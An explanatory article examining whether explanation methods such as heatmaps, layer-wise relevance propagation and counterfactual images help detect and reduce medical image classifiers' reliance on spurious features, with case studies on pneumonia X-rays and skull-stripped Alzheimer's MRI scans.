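# Whether explanation methods reduce reliance on spurious features in medical image classifiers

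## What the claim says and how reliance is measured

A medical image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an X-ray, MRI scan, skin photograph or microscope image and returns a diagnosis or its probability. The network learns from labelled images, and ordinary training lets it use any feature that correlates with the label, not only the signs a doctor would look for. Explanation methods indicate what a model's prediction depended on, for instance by colouring the parts of an X-ray that contributed most to the score. Many researchers hold that these methods can reveal a classifier's reliance on medically irrelevant features and help eliminate that reliance.

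Pneumonia detection is a well-known case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on pooled chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai. They tested it on new patients from the same two places and from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing. The network's AUC was 0.931 on the pooled hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2 percent at NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. Within Mount Sinai and NIH separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUC was only 0.805 and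 0.733.

To test whether an X-ray reveals which hospital it came from, the team trained a second network to identify the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai, and a heatmap of its decisions highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Later accounts tend to conflate the two networks. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes what looks like the same case as a pneumonia model that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that the hospital network used the token and the pneumonia network used the hospital's identity in some form, perhaps through the token and perhaps through other traces. Such traces were widespread in the NIH images, where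 on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with 95 percent certainty.

### Spurious features, shortcut learning and reliance

A spurious feature is an image feature that predicts the label in the collected data but has no medical connection to the disease. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, give the example of a hospital tag on a hand X-ray. The tag has no bearing on the patient's age, but it becomes a spurious feature once it correlates with one age group in the data. They add that deciding what counts as spurious takes domain expertise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists documented cases: the site that took a chest X-ray, the maker of an MRI scanner, surgical ink on skin, chest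 drains, and the markers for left and right. It also mentions cues too subtle for a person to see.

The chest drain does not fit the definition neatly, because doctors insert it to treat the disease itself, a collapsed lung. Researchers still count it as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues explain that it is dangerous because a classifier that has learned to detect drains would miss patients who arrive in an emergency department with a collapsed lung and no drain yet.

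Shortcut learning is a model's use of a spurious feature in place of signs of disease. It is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. According to *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), shortcut learning requires a strong correlation between the feature and the label, so that the disease is much more common in images with the feature than in images without it. Delzer and Bender note that when several cues predict the label, networks tend to use the one that is easiest to fit, and a tag or a colour cast is easier to fit than a lesion. Ordinary testing does not catch this because researchers usually split one collection of images into training and test sets, and the correlation is present in both.

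Reliance is the degree to which a model's output changes when only the feature in question changes. A difference in output between hospitals therefore does not establish reliance on the hospital. A pneumonia model that used only the lungs would still give higher scores at Mount Sinai than at NIH, because more of Mount Sinai's patients have pneumonia. The hospital-naming network showed that X-rays contain information about their origin, which makes a shortcut available, but a given diagnostic model may not use it.

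### Heatmaps, concept scores and counterfactual images

A heatmap gives each pixel or region a score for its contribution to a prediction. The class activation map has the simplest formula. In many image networks, the last stage produces a stack of coarse grids, A₁, A₂ and so on, each recording where a learned pattern occurs in the image. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the grid averages plus a constant. The map applies the same weights at each position: M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u,v). Grad-CAM, the most widely used version, extends the idea to other network designs by taking the weights from gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead passes the output score back through the network layer by layer to the pixels. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that, for networks that compute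 the class score from grid averages in this way, the values of the class activation map add up to the class score minus the constant, all multiplied by the number of positions. The map is therefore a spatial rearrangement of the score and provides no independent evidence of whether the score is right.

Reading heatmaps is also laborious. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that experts have to go through large sets of them by hand to find a shortcut, and one heatmap that shows no shortcut proves little, because that image may not contain the spurious feature. Spectral relevance analysis, which Delzer and Bender use, reduces the work by grouping similar heatmaps, so that a person can inspect a few groups.

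A concept score measures how sensitive a prediction is to a feature the user chose in advance, such as a coloured patch on the skin. The user collects images with and without the patch, and the method finds a direction in the network's internal representation that separates them, called the concept activation vector. The score is the rate at which the class output rises along that direction. Concept scores can therefore pick up features with no fixed place in the image, such as a colour cast, which heatmaps handle badly, but they cannot test for a feature that nobody thought of.

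A counterfactual image is an image altered just enough to change the model's prediction. If the smallest change that turns "healthy" into "pneumonia" is a cloudier lung, the model is probably using the lung, whereas a token added in the corner suggests that it is relying on a spurious feature. Delzer and Bender illustrate this with a classifier of smiling faces trained on photographs with a watermark. One counterfactual adds a smile, and another leaves the mouth unchanged but makes the watermark bolder. Keeping the altered image realistic is technically difficult, but without that constraint the search produces faint, noise-like patterns that change the prediction and that people can't interpret.

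### How an explanation could lead to a changed model

Computing an explanation does not change the model. *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes Grad-CAM and LRP as making a backward pass through a trained network. Other methods feed the network altered copies of an image and record how the output changes. Neither approach changes the network's weights. If f is the trained model and x an image, the explanation is a function E(f, x), and computing it leaves f's output for every image the same. Reliance is a property of f, so it does not change either.

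A doctor who sees a suspicious heatmap may overrule the model, but this changes only one decision and leaves the model the same for the next patient. Even this benefit is uncertain, because Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

Reliance can therefore fall only through a further step. In the most familiar case, a person acts on what the explanation revealed. Someone sees that the heatmaps cluster on a hospital tag, crops the tag out or collects healthy cases that also carry it, and retrains the network. The explanation contributes information here, but that information could have come from elsewhere. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards apart without error. They learned why by looking through the images themselves.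 The emergency department and the wards used machines from different makers, and the hospital's archive stored one maker's images with black and white inverted.

Explanation-guided training builds the explanation into the learning process. It needs a mask, an outline of the image region that should matter, which a person or a program draws. The training objective then becomes

total loss = classification loss + λ × (relevance outside the mask),

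where the heatmap supplies the relevance and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Training adjusts the weights to bring down the sum. Nobody needs to know which artefact the images contain, provided it lies outside the mask. A scanner's characteristic noise, which covers the organ as well as the background, largely escapes the penalty.

The remaining route is to correct for an artefact that an explanation has located. In *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022) developed methods that neutralise the direction corresponding to the artefact in the network's internal representation. One variant adds a layer to the trained network and may need no retraining. Counterfactual distillation, a related method, adds altered images to the training set with labels from a teacher.

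Three questions apply to any experiment: whether the explanation found the shortcut, whether reliance fell, and whether the explanation caused the fall. The answers can differ. For example, an audit may find a shortcut that nobody then corrects, while penalizing a model for using anything outside the lungs may reduce its reliance on a tag that nobody identified.

Finding a shortcut requires more than confirming a known one. If the researchers added the tag to the images themselves, a heatmap that highlights it shows that the method can detect the tag, but not whether someone who didn't know about it would have noticed. After explanation-guided training, a heatmap is also weak evidence that reliance has fallen, because the training optimised the heatmap directly. If the highlighted area moves into the lungs, the model may rely less on the tag, or the penalty may have changed only the heatmap.

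Causation is the hardest of the three to establish because a correction usually adds more than the explanation, such as extra training, extra labels, or a mask that already contains expert knowledge. The experiment needs a comparison arm with all the same additions but no explanation. Corrections without explanations can perform well. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* describes a correction for chest drains that only evens out disease prevalence between images with and without the drain, and it beat all the baselines in the paper's tests by large margins.

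### Measuring reliance from the model's behaviour

The measures in this part use only the model's input images and predictions. None of them relies on heatmaps, so they are suitable for evaluating heatmaps.

The most direct is the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues. It applies where a spurious feature goes along with one class, call it j. Take the images that lack the feature and that the model does not assign to j, add the feature to each, and count the share that switch:

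spurious score = P(prediction with the feature added is j | prediction without it is not j).

If a model assigns 200 hand X-rays to the older age groups, and pasting in the hospital tag moves 180 of them to the youngest group, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious when its score exceeds 0.85 and normal when it stays below 0.1 for every class and every feature they tested. The score closely fits the definition of reliance because only the feature changes in the image. But it counts only changed predictions, so a tag that raises the probability of disease from 5 to 45 percent may not affect it. The test also requires adding the feature convincingly, which is easy for a tag but hard for the look of a scanner.

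Group accuracies can be computed without editing images, as long as there is a record of which images have the feature. The images fall into four groups, depending on whether the disease is present and whether the feature is present. The average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the four accuracies, and the worst group accuracy is the lowest of them. Delzer and Bender built several of their datasets with group shares of 49, 1, 1 and 49 percent. The table shows what two hypothetical models would score on such data. One relies only on the marker, and the other relies only on the disease and is right nine times in ten.

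| Group | Share of images | Model that reads only the marker | Model that reads only the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no marker | 49% | 100% | 90% |
| Healthy, marker | 1% | 0% | 90% |
| Diseased, no marker | 1% | 0% | 90% |
| Diseased, marker | 49% | 100% | 90% |
| **Overall accuracy** | | **98%** | **90%** |
| **Average group accuracy** | | **50%** | **90%** |
| **Worst group accuracy** | | **0%** | **90%** |

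Of the two classifiers, the one that relies on the marker has the higher overall accuracy, so it would be chosen on that measure. But its average accuracy across groups is no better than chance, and it misclassifies every patient for whom the marker and the disease disagree.

The small groups are also the method's weak point. Delzer and Bender used 1,000 images per dataset to imitate the scarcity of medical data, which left eight training images and two validation images in each one-percent group. With two images, the measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, so it gives a researcher almost no guidance for tuning a correction. Their final test sets were much larger. A low score in one group is still only indirect evidence of reliance, since the cases in that group may be harder for some other reason.

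In a shifted test set, the link between the spurious feature and the label is absent or reversed. The model that uses only the marker has an AUC of 0.98 on the data in the table, 0.5 on a test set where half the patients in each class carry the marker, and 0.02 on one where the link is reversed. A model that uses only signs of the disease would have the same AUC on all three.

Researchers often use images from another hospital as their shifted test set, but this is a less precise test because the patients, machines and labelling change along with the marker. Chapagai and colleagues trained a network at NIH, and its AUC, averaged over ten findings, rose from 0.829 there to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi. They attributed the rise to cleaner labels in Vietnam. A rise of that size could easily hide a drop in performance caused by reliance on a shortcut.

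Zech and colleagues isolated the effect by assembling training sets of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai, with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at each hospital. When the rate was 5 percent at both, the network's AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals together and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the two together and 0.641 in Indiana. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease in training therefore improved performance at the training hospitals and worsened it in Indiana. This comparison, which used no heatmaps, is good evidence that the network relied on hospital identity.

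### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes an early, modest version of the claim, that explanations help to detect Clever Hans predictors and that understanding a system's weaknesses is the first step towards improving it. Anders and colleagues go further, and their title refers to removal as well as detection. In medicine, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reviews and extends Reveal2Revise, an existing framework that combines detection and correction, and acknowledges that the work often requires a great deal of labelling by experts. Delzer and Bender offer the most direct recent support. In their comparison, corrections based on explanations generally did better than corrections without them, and the most consistent method was counterfactual distillation, which Bender helped devise.

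Heatmaps have also gained support as a safeguard in the clinic, which does not require changing the model. Qian and colleagues expect explanation methods to make MRI systems more transparent and trustworthy, but say the techniques are still in their infancy for that purpose. Chapagai and colleagues cite international consensus guidance on trustworthy AI in health care that includes explainability among its six principles.

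Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps, concept scores and a method that ranks training images by influence. They found them ineffective at detecting reliance on a spurious feature when the user did not already know what the feature was, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Heatmaps also pointed to spurious features in models that did not rely on them. *RoentMod* cites the more basic concern that some heatmaps hardly change when researchers replace a network's weights with random ones. The Grad-CAM maps that Chapagai and colleagues examined did change, so this is not true of every method and model.

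Those heatmaps also added little to error detection. Chapagai and colleagues measured how far each heatmap concentrated on the chest, over about 300,000 decisions for each of two networks, and tested whether this helped distinguish right decisions from wrong ones at three sites. Adding the measure to an error detector based on the model's own confidence and calibrated at the training hospital never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. This is strong evidence against using heatmaps to warn clinicians of errors at the bedside. It is weaker evidence against using them to find shortcuts, because a model can be right about a patient for a bad reason, and because a chest drain lies inside the chest, so this measure would not detect reliance on it.

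It is hard to say how often researchers use explanations to detect shortcuts and how often to correct them. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a 2024 scoping review by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, covers 173 papers published since 2010 and analyses 37 in detail. It divides detection into model-centric, data-centric, and uncertainty- and bias-based approaches, and mitigation into data manipulation, the disentangling or suppression of features, and the use of domain knowledge. Neither list has a category for explanation methods. A heatmap audit would presumably come under model-centric detection and a heatmap penalty under domain knowledge, so the review's categories don't show how often explanations are used for each purpose.

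The review is clearer about the field at large: most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it.

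## Alzheimer's disease in MRI: brain outlines and relevance penalties

Alzheimer's disease, the most common form of dementia, shrinks the brain. On an MRI scan, this shrinkage, or atrophy, appears as a smaller hippocampus, wider ventricles (the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain) and more fluid between the brain and the skull. Doctors use atrophy as a marker of the disease. A classifier that receives the whole scan can also learn from the scalp, skull and neck, so many research groups first remove these by skull-stripping, in which a program draws a mask around the brain and sets everything outside it to zero.

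A neurology group at the Medical University of Graz has looked for shortcuts with and without skull-stripping. In *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (2022), Tinauer, Heber and colleagues trained networks on whole-head scans with a penalty on LRP relevance outside the brain. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues argued that removing non-brain tissue also creates a shortcut, because it gives the brain a sharp artificial outline. Both studies depend on LRP heatmaps.

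### How LRP computes a heatmap

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, devised LRP to divide a classifier's score among the pixels of an image. LRP treats the output score for a class as the total relevance and divides it among the neurons in the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below that, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels, or the voxels of a 3D scan. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel or voxel scores add up to the output score. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

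Versions of LRP differ in how a neuron divides its portion. In an ordinary network, neuron k takes the activations aⱼ of the neurons below it, multiplies each by a connection weight wⱼₖ, and adds them up together with a constant bₖ, the bias. It outputs the result if that is positive and zero otherwise:

aₖ = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ).

The general rule separates the connections that excite neuron k from those that inhibit it, and gives the exciting ones a weight α and the inhibiting ones a weight β, with α − β = 1. The Graz group chose α = 1 and β = 0, which leaves only the exciting connections:

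Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺) Rₖ.

Here Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k, and w⁺ is the weight if positive and zero otherwise. The rule divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to each one's positive contribution to its activation.

Suppose an output neuron with zero bias receives input from two neurons. One responds to the ventricles and contributes 6 (activation 2 × weight 3). The other responds to the scalp and contributes 2 (activation 4 × weight 0.5). The output is 8, and the rule assigns 6 to the ventricle neuron and 2 to the scalp neuron. If the scalp neuron's weight is −0.5 instead, the output drops to 4, and the rule assigns all 4 to the ventricle neuron and nothing to the scalp neuron, even though removing the scalp neuron would raise the output to 6. A heatmap made with this rule can therefore miss a region that the model relies on if that region lowers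 the score for the class. In principle, a network could also satisfy a penalty on scalp relevance while still using the scalp, through negative weights.

The Graz networks keep every bias at zero or below, as Montavon and colleagues recommend. The rule then matches deep Taylor decomposition, the method presented in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). This method approximates each neuron's relevance with a linear function of the neurons below it. The 2022 study labels its heatmaps "deep Taylor decomposition".

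Leaving out the negative weights also produces heatmaps that hardly depend on the last layers, which make the decision. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed that each downward step then multiplies by a matrix without negative entries. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every input into the same pattern at a different scale. In VGG-16, a standard network for photographs, the rule gave almost the same heatmap for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". They concluded that such maps tend to highlight low-level features of the image, and they mention an earlier Alzheimer's MRI study that used the rule.

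It is unclear how badly this affects the Graz networks, which have only eight convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The convergence is slower in convolutional layers, where each neuron connects to a small neighbourhood. Tinauer and colleagues knew of the objection in 2022 and cited work in which deep Taylor decomposition passed such checks after the researchers computed maps for all classes and removed the less relevant pixels. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) partly defends this family of methods, finding that the maps reliably show which regions matter when covered, even though they are insensitive to randomised weights. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that under certain LRP rules an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance. A bright edge in one of these heatmaps is therefore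 weak evidence by itself that the network relies on that edge, though it is a reason to test it.

### Training with a penalty on relevance outside the brain

The 2022 study used 264 scans from 128 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 378 scans from 290 healthy volunteers of similar age. All the scans came from one Siemens scanner and used the same protocol, so the classifier could not use differences between scanners as a shortcut. The team cut a published 3D network from 42 million trainable parameters to 0.3 million because the original was likely to memorise such a small dataset.

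They trained this network on whole-head scans, on skull-stripped scans, and on whole-head scans with the relevance penalty. For each of these, they trained one model on unaligned scans, one on scans after a linear alignment of the whole head to a standard brain, and one on scans after a nonlinear alignment, which also warps the image locally. This made nine models in all.

For the penalty, the program computes a heatmap of every training scan from the network's current weights and adds up the relevance inside the brain mask. The training objective is

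total loss = classification loss − Σᵥ RᵥMᵥ,

where Rᵥ is the relevance of voxel v, and Mᵥ is 1 inside the brain and 0 outside. As written, the extra term rewards relevance inside the brain. But the total relevance is constant, so whatever the inside gains the outside loses, and the formula is equivalent to the general penalty on relevance outside the mask with λ = 1.

The table gives the balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracy on patients and the accuracy on healthy people.

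| Alignment | Whole head | Skull-stripped | Whole head with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| Linear | 74.3% | 79.5% | 86.2% |
| Nonlinear | 77.6% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

In heatmaps from the ordinary whole-head networks, the most relevant voxels lay in the scalp and skull. In the skull-stripped networks, they lay mostly along the surface of the brain, where the mask had created a new edge. In the networks trained with the relevance penalty, they lay deep in the brain, next to the ventricles. Relevance was also more concentrated with the penalty. The top 10 percent of voxels held about 75 percent of the relevance, compared with 35 percent after skull-stripping and 20 percent for the whole head.

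The shift of relevance into the brain is not very informative, because the loss rewarded it and the team selected only penalised models with at least 90 percent of their relevance inside the mask. The location of the relevance next to the ventricles is more informative, because the mask covered the entire brain and did not favour that region.

Apart from the heatmaps, the accuracies are the only evidence that the penalty changed the model. Compared with ordinary training on the same whole-head scans, the penalty raised balanced accuracy by 9.4, 11.9 and 5.9 points. On unaligned scans, the share of patients that the network identified rose from 56 to 75 percent. Differences this large mean that the penalty changed how the networks classified many scans, not only their heatmaps. The study had no separate test set, and the team chose its models on the same folds it used to report accuracy. This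 probably inflates all the figures, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of ten points between training methods compared on the same folds.

Higher accuracy does not establish that the network relied less on the scalp. The penalty might have helped in another way, such as by restricting a small network to fewer voxels and so reducing memorisation. A direct test would blank out the scalp, or replace it with another person's, and compare how much the prediction changed with and without the penalty. The study does not include such a test. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) builds one into a benchmark of clothing pictures placed on photographic backgrounds. In the training images, a coloured square, the background or a colour cast is correlated with the label. The networks are then evaluated on images where that cue is random.

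The skull-stripped networks help test whether the explanation caused the improvement. They used the same kind of brain mask without a heatmap, so they control for the information in the mask. Networks trained with the relevance penalty beat them by 3.0, 6.7 and 1.4 points, but accuracies varied by three to six points between folds, so only the result for linear alignment looks like more than noise. Skull-stripping is also an imperfect control because it adds an edge of its own to the image.

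The advantage over skull-stripping did not reappear when the group tried the penalty on another kind of scan. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, used R2* maps, which record how fast the MRI signal decays and closely track iron in the grey matter. They had 226 scans of patients and 226 of healthy people, and this time used separate test sets and ten random splits. The penalty again raised accuracy on whole-head scans greatly, from 64.2 to 75.9 percent, but skull-stripping achieved 77.0 percent.

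In their discussion, Tinauer and colleagues nonetheless call the penalised network the best-performing one. They base this on the heatmaps, which they aligned to a standard brain and clustered by similarity. Only the penalised network's clusters matched the division between patients and healthy people. This may mean that the network used a more consistent sign of disease, or only that the penalty shaped its heatmaps.

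The 2022 study also concludes that the penalty neutralises the effects of preprocessing. The penalised networks' heatmaps do look alike across alignments, but their accuracy was about as sensitive to alignment as that of the other networks. It varied by 5.5 points between alignments, compared with 4.5 points for the skull-stripped networks and 6.4 for the ordinary whole-head networks.

A brain mask also separates signs of disease from spurious features only crudely, because both can occur inside and outside the brain. Tinauer and colleagues list possible sources of the signal near the ventricles: enlarged ventricles, white matter damage, iron, and deposits of gadolinium, a contrast agent that doctors inject for some MRI scans. Gadolinium deposits would reflect earlier medical examinations rather than Alzheimer's disease, but the penalty would not discourage the classifier from using them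 because they lie inside the brain. *Temporalis muscle biomarkers from routine brain MRI and risk of dementia* investigates a chewing muscle at the side of the head, outside the brain, as a possible marker of dementia risk. If that marker is valid, some of the relevance outside the brain was medically meaningful.

A separate study gives some support to the original finding that ordinary networks use regions outside the brain. Nicolae and Mocanu (2026), in *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, trained a different type of network on 1,075 scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). Its Grad-CAM heatmaps frequently highlighted the skull, the eye sockets and the background. Because these heatmaps were not made with LRP, the original finding is less likely to be a quirk of that method, though the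 evidence still comes from heatmaps alone.

### Eight versions of the same scans

The skull-stripping study of December 2025 comes closer to an experiment on the image itself. Tinauer and colleagues took 990 ADNI scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people, matched for age and sex. They aligned every scan to a standard brain with local warping and made a skull-stripped copy. They made three black-and-white versions of each aligned scan and each stripped copy, turning every voxel brighter than a threshold white and every other voxel black. This removes the contrast between grey and white matter and leaves only shapes. The thresholds were 13.75, 27.5 and 41.25 percent of the typical brightness of white matter. At the lowest threshold, most of the brain turns white and the stripped image is close to a silhouette. Judging by their heatmaps, the networks began to use the ventricles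 at the middle threshold and the hippocampus at the highest.

The team trained the same small network on each of the eight versions, using ten random splits of the people into training, validation and test sets and three random starting points per split. They discarded any of the resulting 30 runs per version that failed to converge. Each person's scans were all kept in the same set, so a network could not score well by recognising people it had already seen.

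Tinauer and colleagues also tested the trained networks on their own scans from Graz, 358 from patients and 401 from healthy people, and give those results in a supplement. The table shows the mean accuracy in both collections.

| Version of the scan | Skull kept, ADNI | Skull kept, Graz | Skull-stripped, ADNI | Skull-stripped, Graz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grey values | 71.1% | 72.3% | 81.6% | 72.9% |
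| Black and white, 13.75% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Black and white, 27.5% | 72.7% | 51.9% | 79.6% | 52.2% |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78.0% | 69.5% | 81.6% | about 68% |

On the ADNI scans, skull-stripping raised accuracy from 71.1 to 81.6 percent. Also removing the contrast between grey and white matter made little difference, and the three skull-stripped black-and-white versions reached 78.1, 79.6 and 81.6 percent. The team compared each version, run by run, with the skull-stripped version that kept all grey levels, using a test that counts the scans that only one of the two networks classifies correctly. Of 600 comparisons of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, 120 showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing, and only 13 of those involved the skull-stripped black-and-white versions.

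### What the altered scans prove and what the heatmaps suggest

In ADNI, a network given little more than the outline of the skull-stripped brain can separate patients from healthy people about as accurately as one given all the grey values. This result held over many training runs and does not depend on heatmaps.

The network trained on full grey values does not necessarily rely on shape. Each version had its own network, and a network trained without the grey-white contrast can use only the features that remain. Two networks can both reach 80 percent using different features. To measure reliance, the researchers would have had to keep one trained network fixed and change only the outline in its input, and they did not report doing so.

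The heatmaps are supposed to fill this gap. For the network trained on full-grey skull-stripped scans, they concentrated at the tissue boundary and resembled those of the networks trained on black-and-white stripped scans. The correlation was 0.58 for the version closest to a silhouette, 0.56 for the middle threshold and 0.51 for the highest, compared with 0.13 for the network trained on full-grey scans with the skull. Tinauer and colleagues infer that the features behind the classification lie mainly in the volume and shape of the brain mask.

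This inference is plausible but weaker than it looks from the numbers. The study's LRP rule assigns no relevance to voxels with the value zero. Skull-stripping sets everything outside the brain to zero, so the heatmaps of any two stripped networks must agree there, which accounts for some of their resemblance. The differences among 0.58, 0.56 and 0.51 are no larger than the variation between runs. When the team compared only the regions holding the top 40 percent of the relevance, those of the full-grey stripped network and its black-and-white counterparts overlapped by 24 to 31 percent of their combined area. This LRP rule may also highlight low-level features such as sharp edges regardless of what the later layers do with them.

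The heatmaps suggested where in the image the full-grey network finds its evidence, and the altered scans showed that such evidence would be enough for classification. The group had noticed the bright outline in the 2022 heatmaps before it designed the black-and-white experiment, so this is a reasonable example of an explanation leading researchers to a possible shortcut that nobody had planted.

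A more benign explanation is that skull-stripping helps by removing noise and irrelevant features. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* gives this explanation for a similar gain, from 78.2 to 82.0 percent, in an MRI classifier. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this explanation from the Graz group's. The program computes the mask from the scan, so stripping adds no new information about the patient. It can only make some of the existing information easier to learn, by removing distractions or by tracing the brain's outline.

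With the skull left in place, converting the scan to black and white at the highest threshold raised accuracy from 71.1 to 78.0 percent. This gave most of the benefit of skull-stripping without an artificial edge around the brain, using an image that emphasises internal shapes such as the ventricles. Tinauer and colleagues allow for this by attributing performance to strong contrasts in general, whether they come from anatomy or preprocessing. The result counts against the narrower claim in their title, that skull-stripping induces the shortcut.

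The Graz scans give the best behavioural evidence that the networks trained on skull-stripped scans are fragile in some way. On full-grey scans with the skull, accuracy was about the same in both collections, at 71.1 percent in ADNI and 72.3 percent in Graz. On full-grey stripped scans it fell from 81.6 percent in ADNI to 72.9 percent in Graz, so the ten-point advantage of skull-stripping shrank to less than one point. Two of the stripped black-and-white versions were near chance in Graz. After skull-stripping, brain volumes in the Graz scans were systematically offset from those in ADNI, despite identical preprocessing. A network that had learned a cut-off for brain size in one collection would apply the wrong cut-off in the other.

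That cannot be the full explanation, because two of the black-and-white versions with the skull also fell to about 52 percent, although their volumes were similar in the two collections. Perhaps a fixed brightness threshold cuts out different shapes on a different scanner. The change of hospital altered several things at once, including how the researchers recruited patients and healthy people. Within ADNI, the matching covered age and sex but not site. Tinauer and colleagues list some sites that supplied only patients or only healthy people to the pool they drew from, so scanner differences are another possible cue.

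*A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images* compares 28 model variants on raw images and on images with the skull and background removed. Removal lowered mean accuracy on the internal test set from 99.1 to 98.0 percent but raised it on a test set from another source from 89.5 to 93.8 percent, as one would expect if it took away a shortcut. In the Alzheimer's study, by contrast, skull-stripping brought a large gain on internal test data and almost none on external data, which fits better with the networks having learned a cue specific to ADNI.

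### Whether the brain's outline is spurious

A spurious feature has no medical connection to the disease, but the brain's outline is at least partly connected to Alzheimer's disease. The disease destroys brain tissue, which shrinks the brain and changes its outline. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines a shortcut as reliance on cues that are predictive in training but not causally related to the task. By this definition too, a model that detects atrophy from the outline is not using a shortcut, because atrophy is an effect of the disease.

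The Graz group's own work supports this. In 2022 Tinauer and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to three numbers per scan: the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles. Its balanced accuracy was 82.0 percent, higher than that of any ordinary whole-head network and level with that of the best network using skull-stripped scans. The 2025 study describes volume as "artificially introduced yet well-established", which comes close to conceding the point. Its introduction lists structural atrophy among the proper markers that skull-stripping might cause a network to overlook, and its results show networks doing well on little besides shape.

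The outline could be a spurious feature because part of it does not come from atrophy. A program draws the mask, and its errors may depend on the patient. *Positron emission tomography and magnetic resonance imaging methods and datasets*, which documents scans from a study of inherited Alzheimer's disease, reports that atrophy, damaged white matter and head movement made a widely used program mark out brain regions less accurately, and that these problems are probably more common in people with symptoms. If the Graz group's masking software behaves similarly, its errors in the outline would predict the diagnosis. Those errors would change with a new version of the program, and no doctor would accept them as a sign of the disease. The nonlinear alignment adds to the problem. It warps every brain towards the same template, so the remaining differences in outline reflect both atrophy that the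 warping failed to remove and errors in the warping.

The 2025 study does not separate the effect of atrophy from that of masking errors. Its central claim depends on this distinction, because networks that rely mostly on atrophy have found a legitimate though crude sign of disease, while networks that rely mostly on masking errors have learned a true shortcut. The loss of accuracy in Graz suggests that masking contributes something that does not carry over to other data, but a network that relied on true brain volume could also fail if the masks in one collection were consistently tighter than in the other. A cleaner test would mask the same patients' scans with two different programs, run one trained network on both versions, and count how many diagnoses change. Each patient's atrophy is the same in both versions, so any change would come from the mask.

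The brain outline is also a blunt marker of Alzheimer's disease, because brains shrink with age and in other dementias too. In both Graz studies, the networks only had to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. A classifier that measures overall shrinkage can do well at that and still be of little use to a doctor who has to decide which dementia a patient has. Tinauer and colleagues acknowledge that such distinctions would matter more in the clinic. This is a good reason to want a classifier that uses finer signs, but it doesn't make the outline spurious in the way a hospital tag is.

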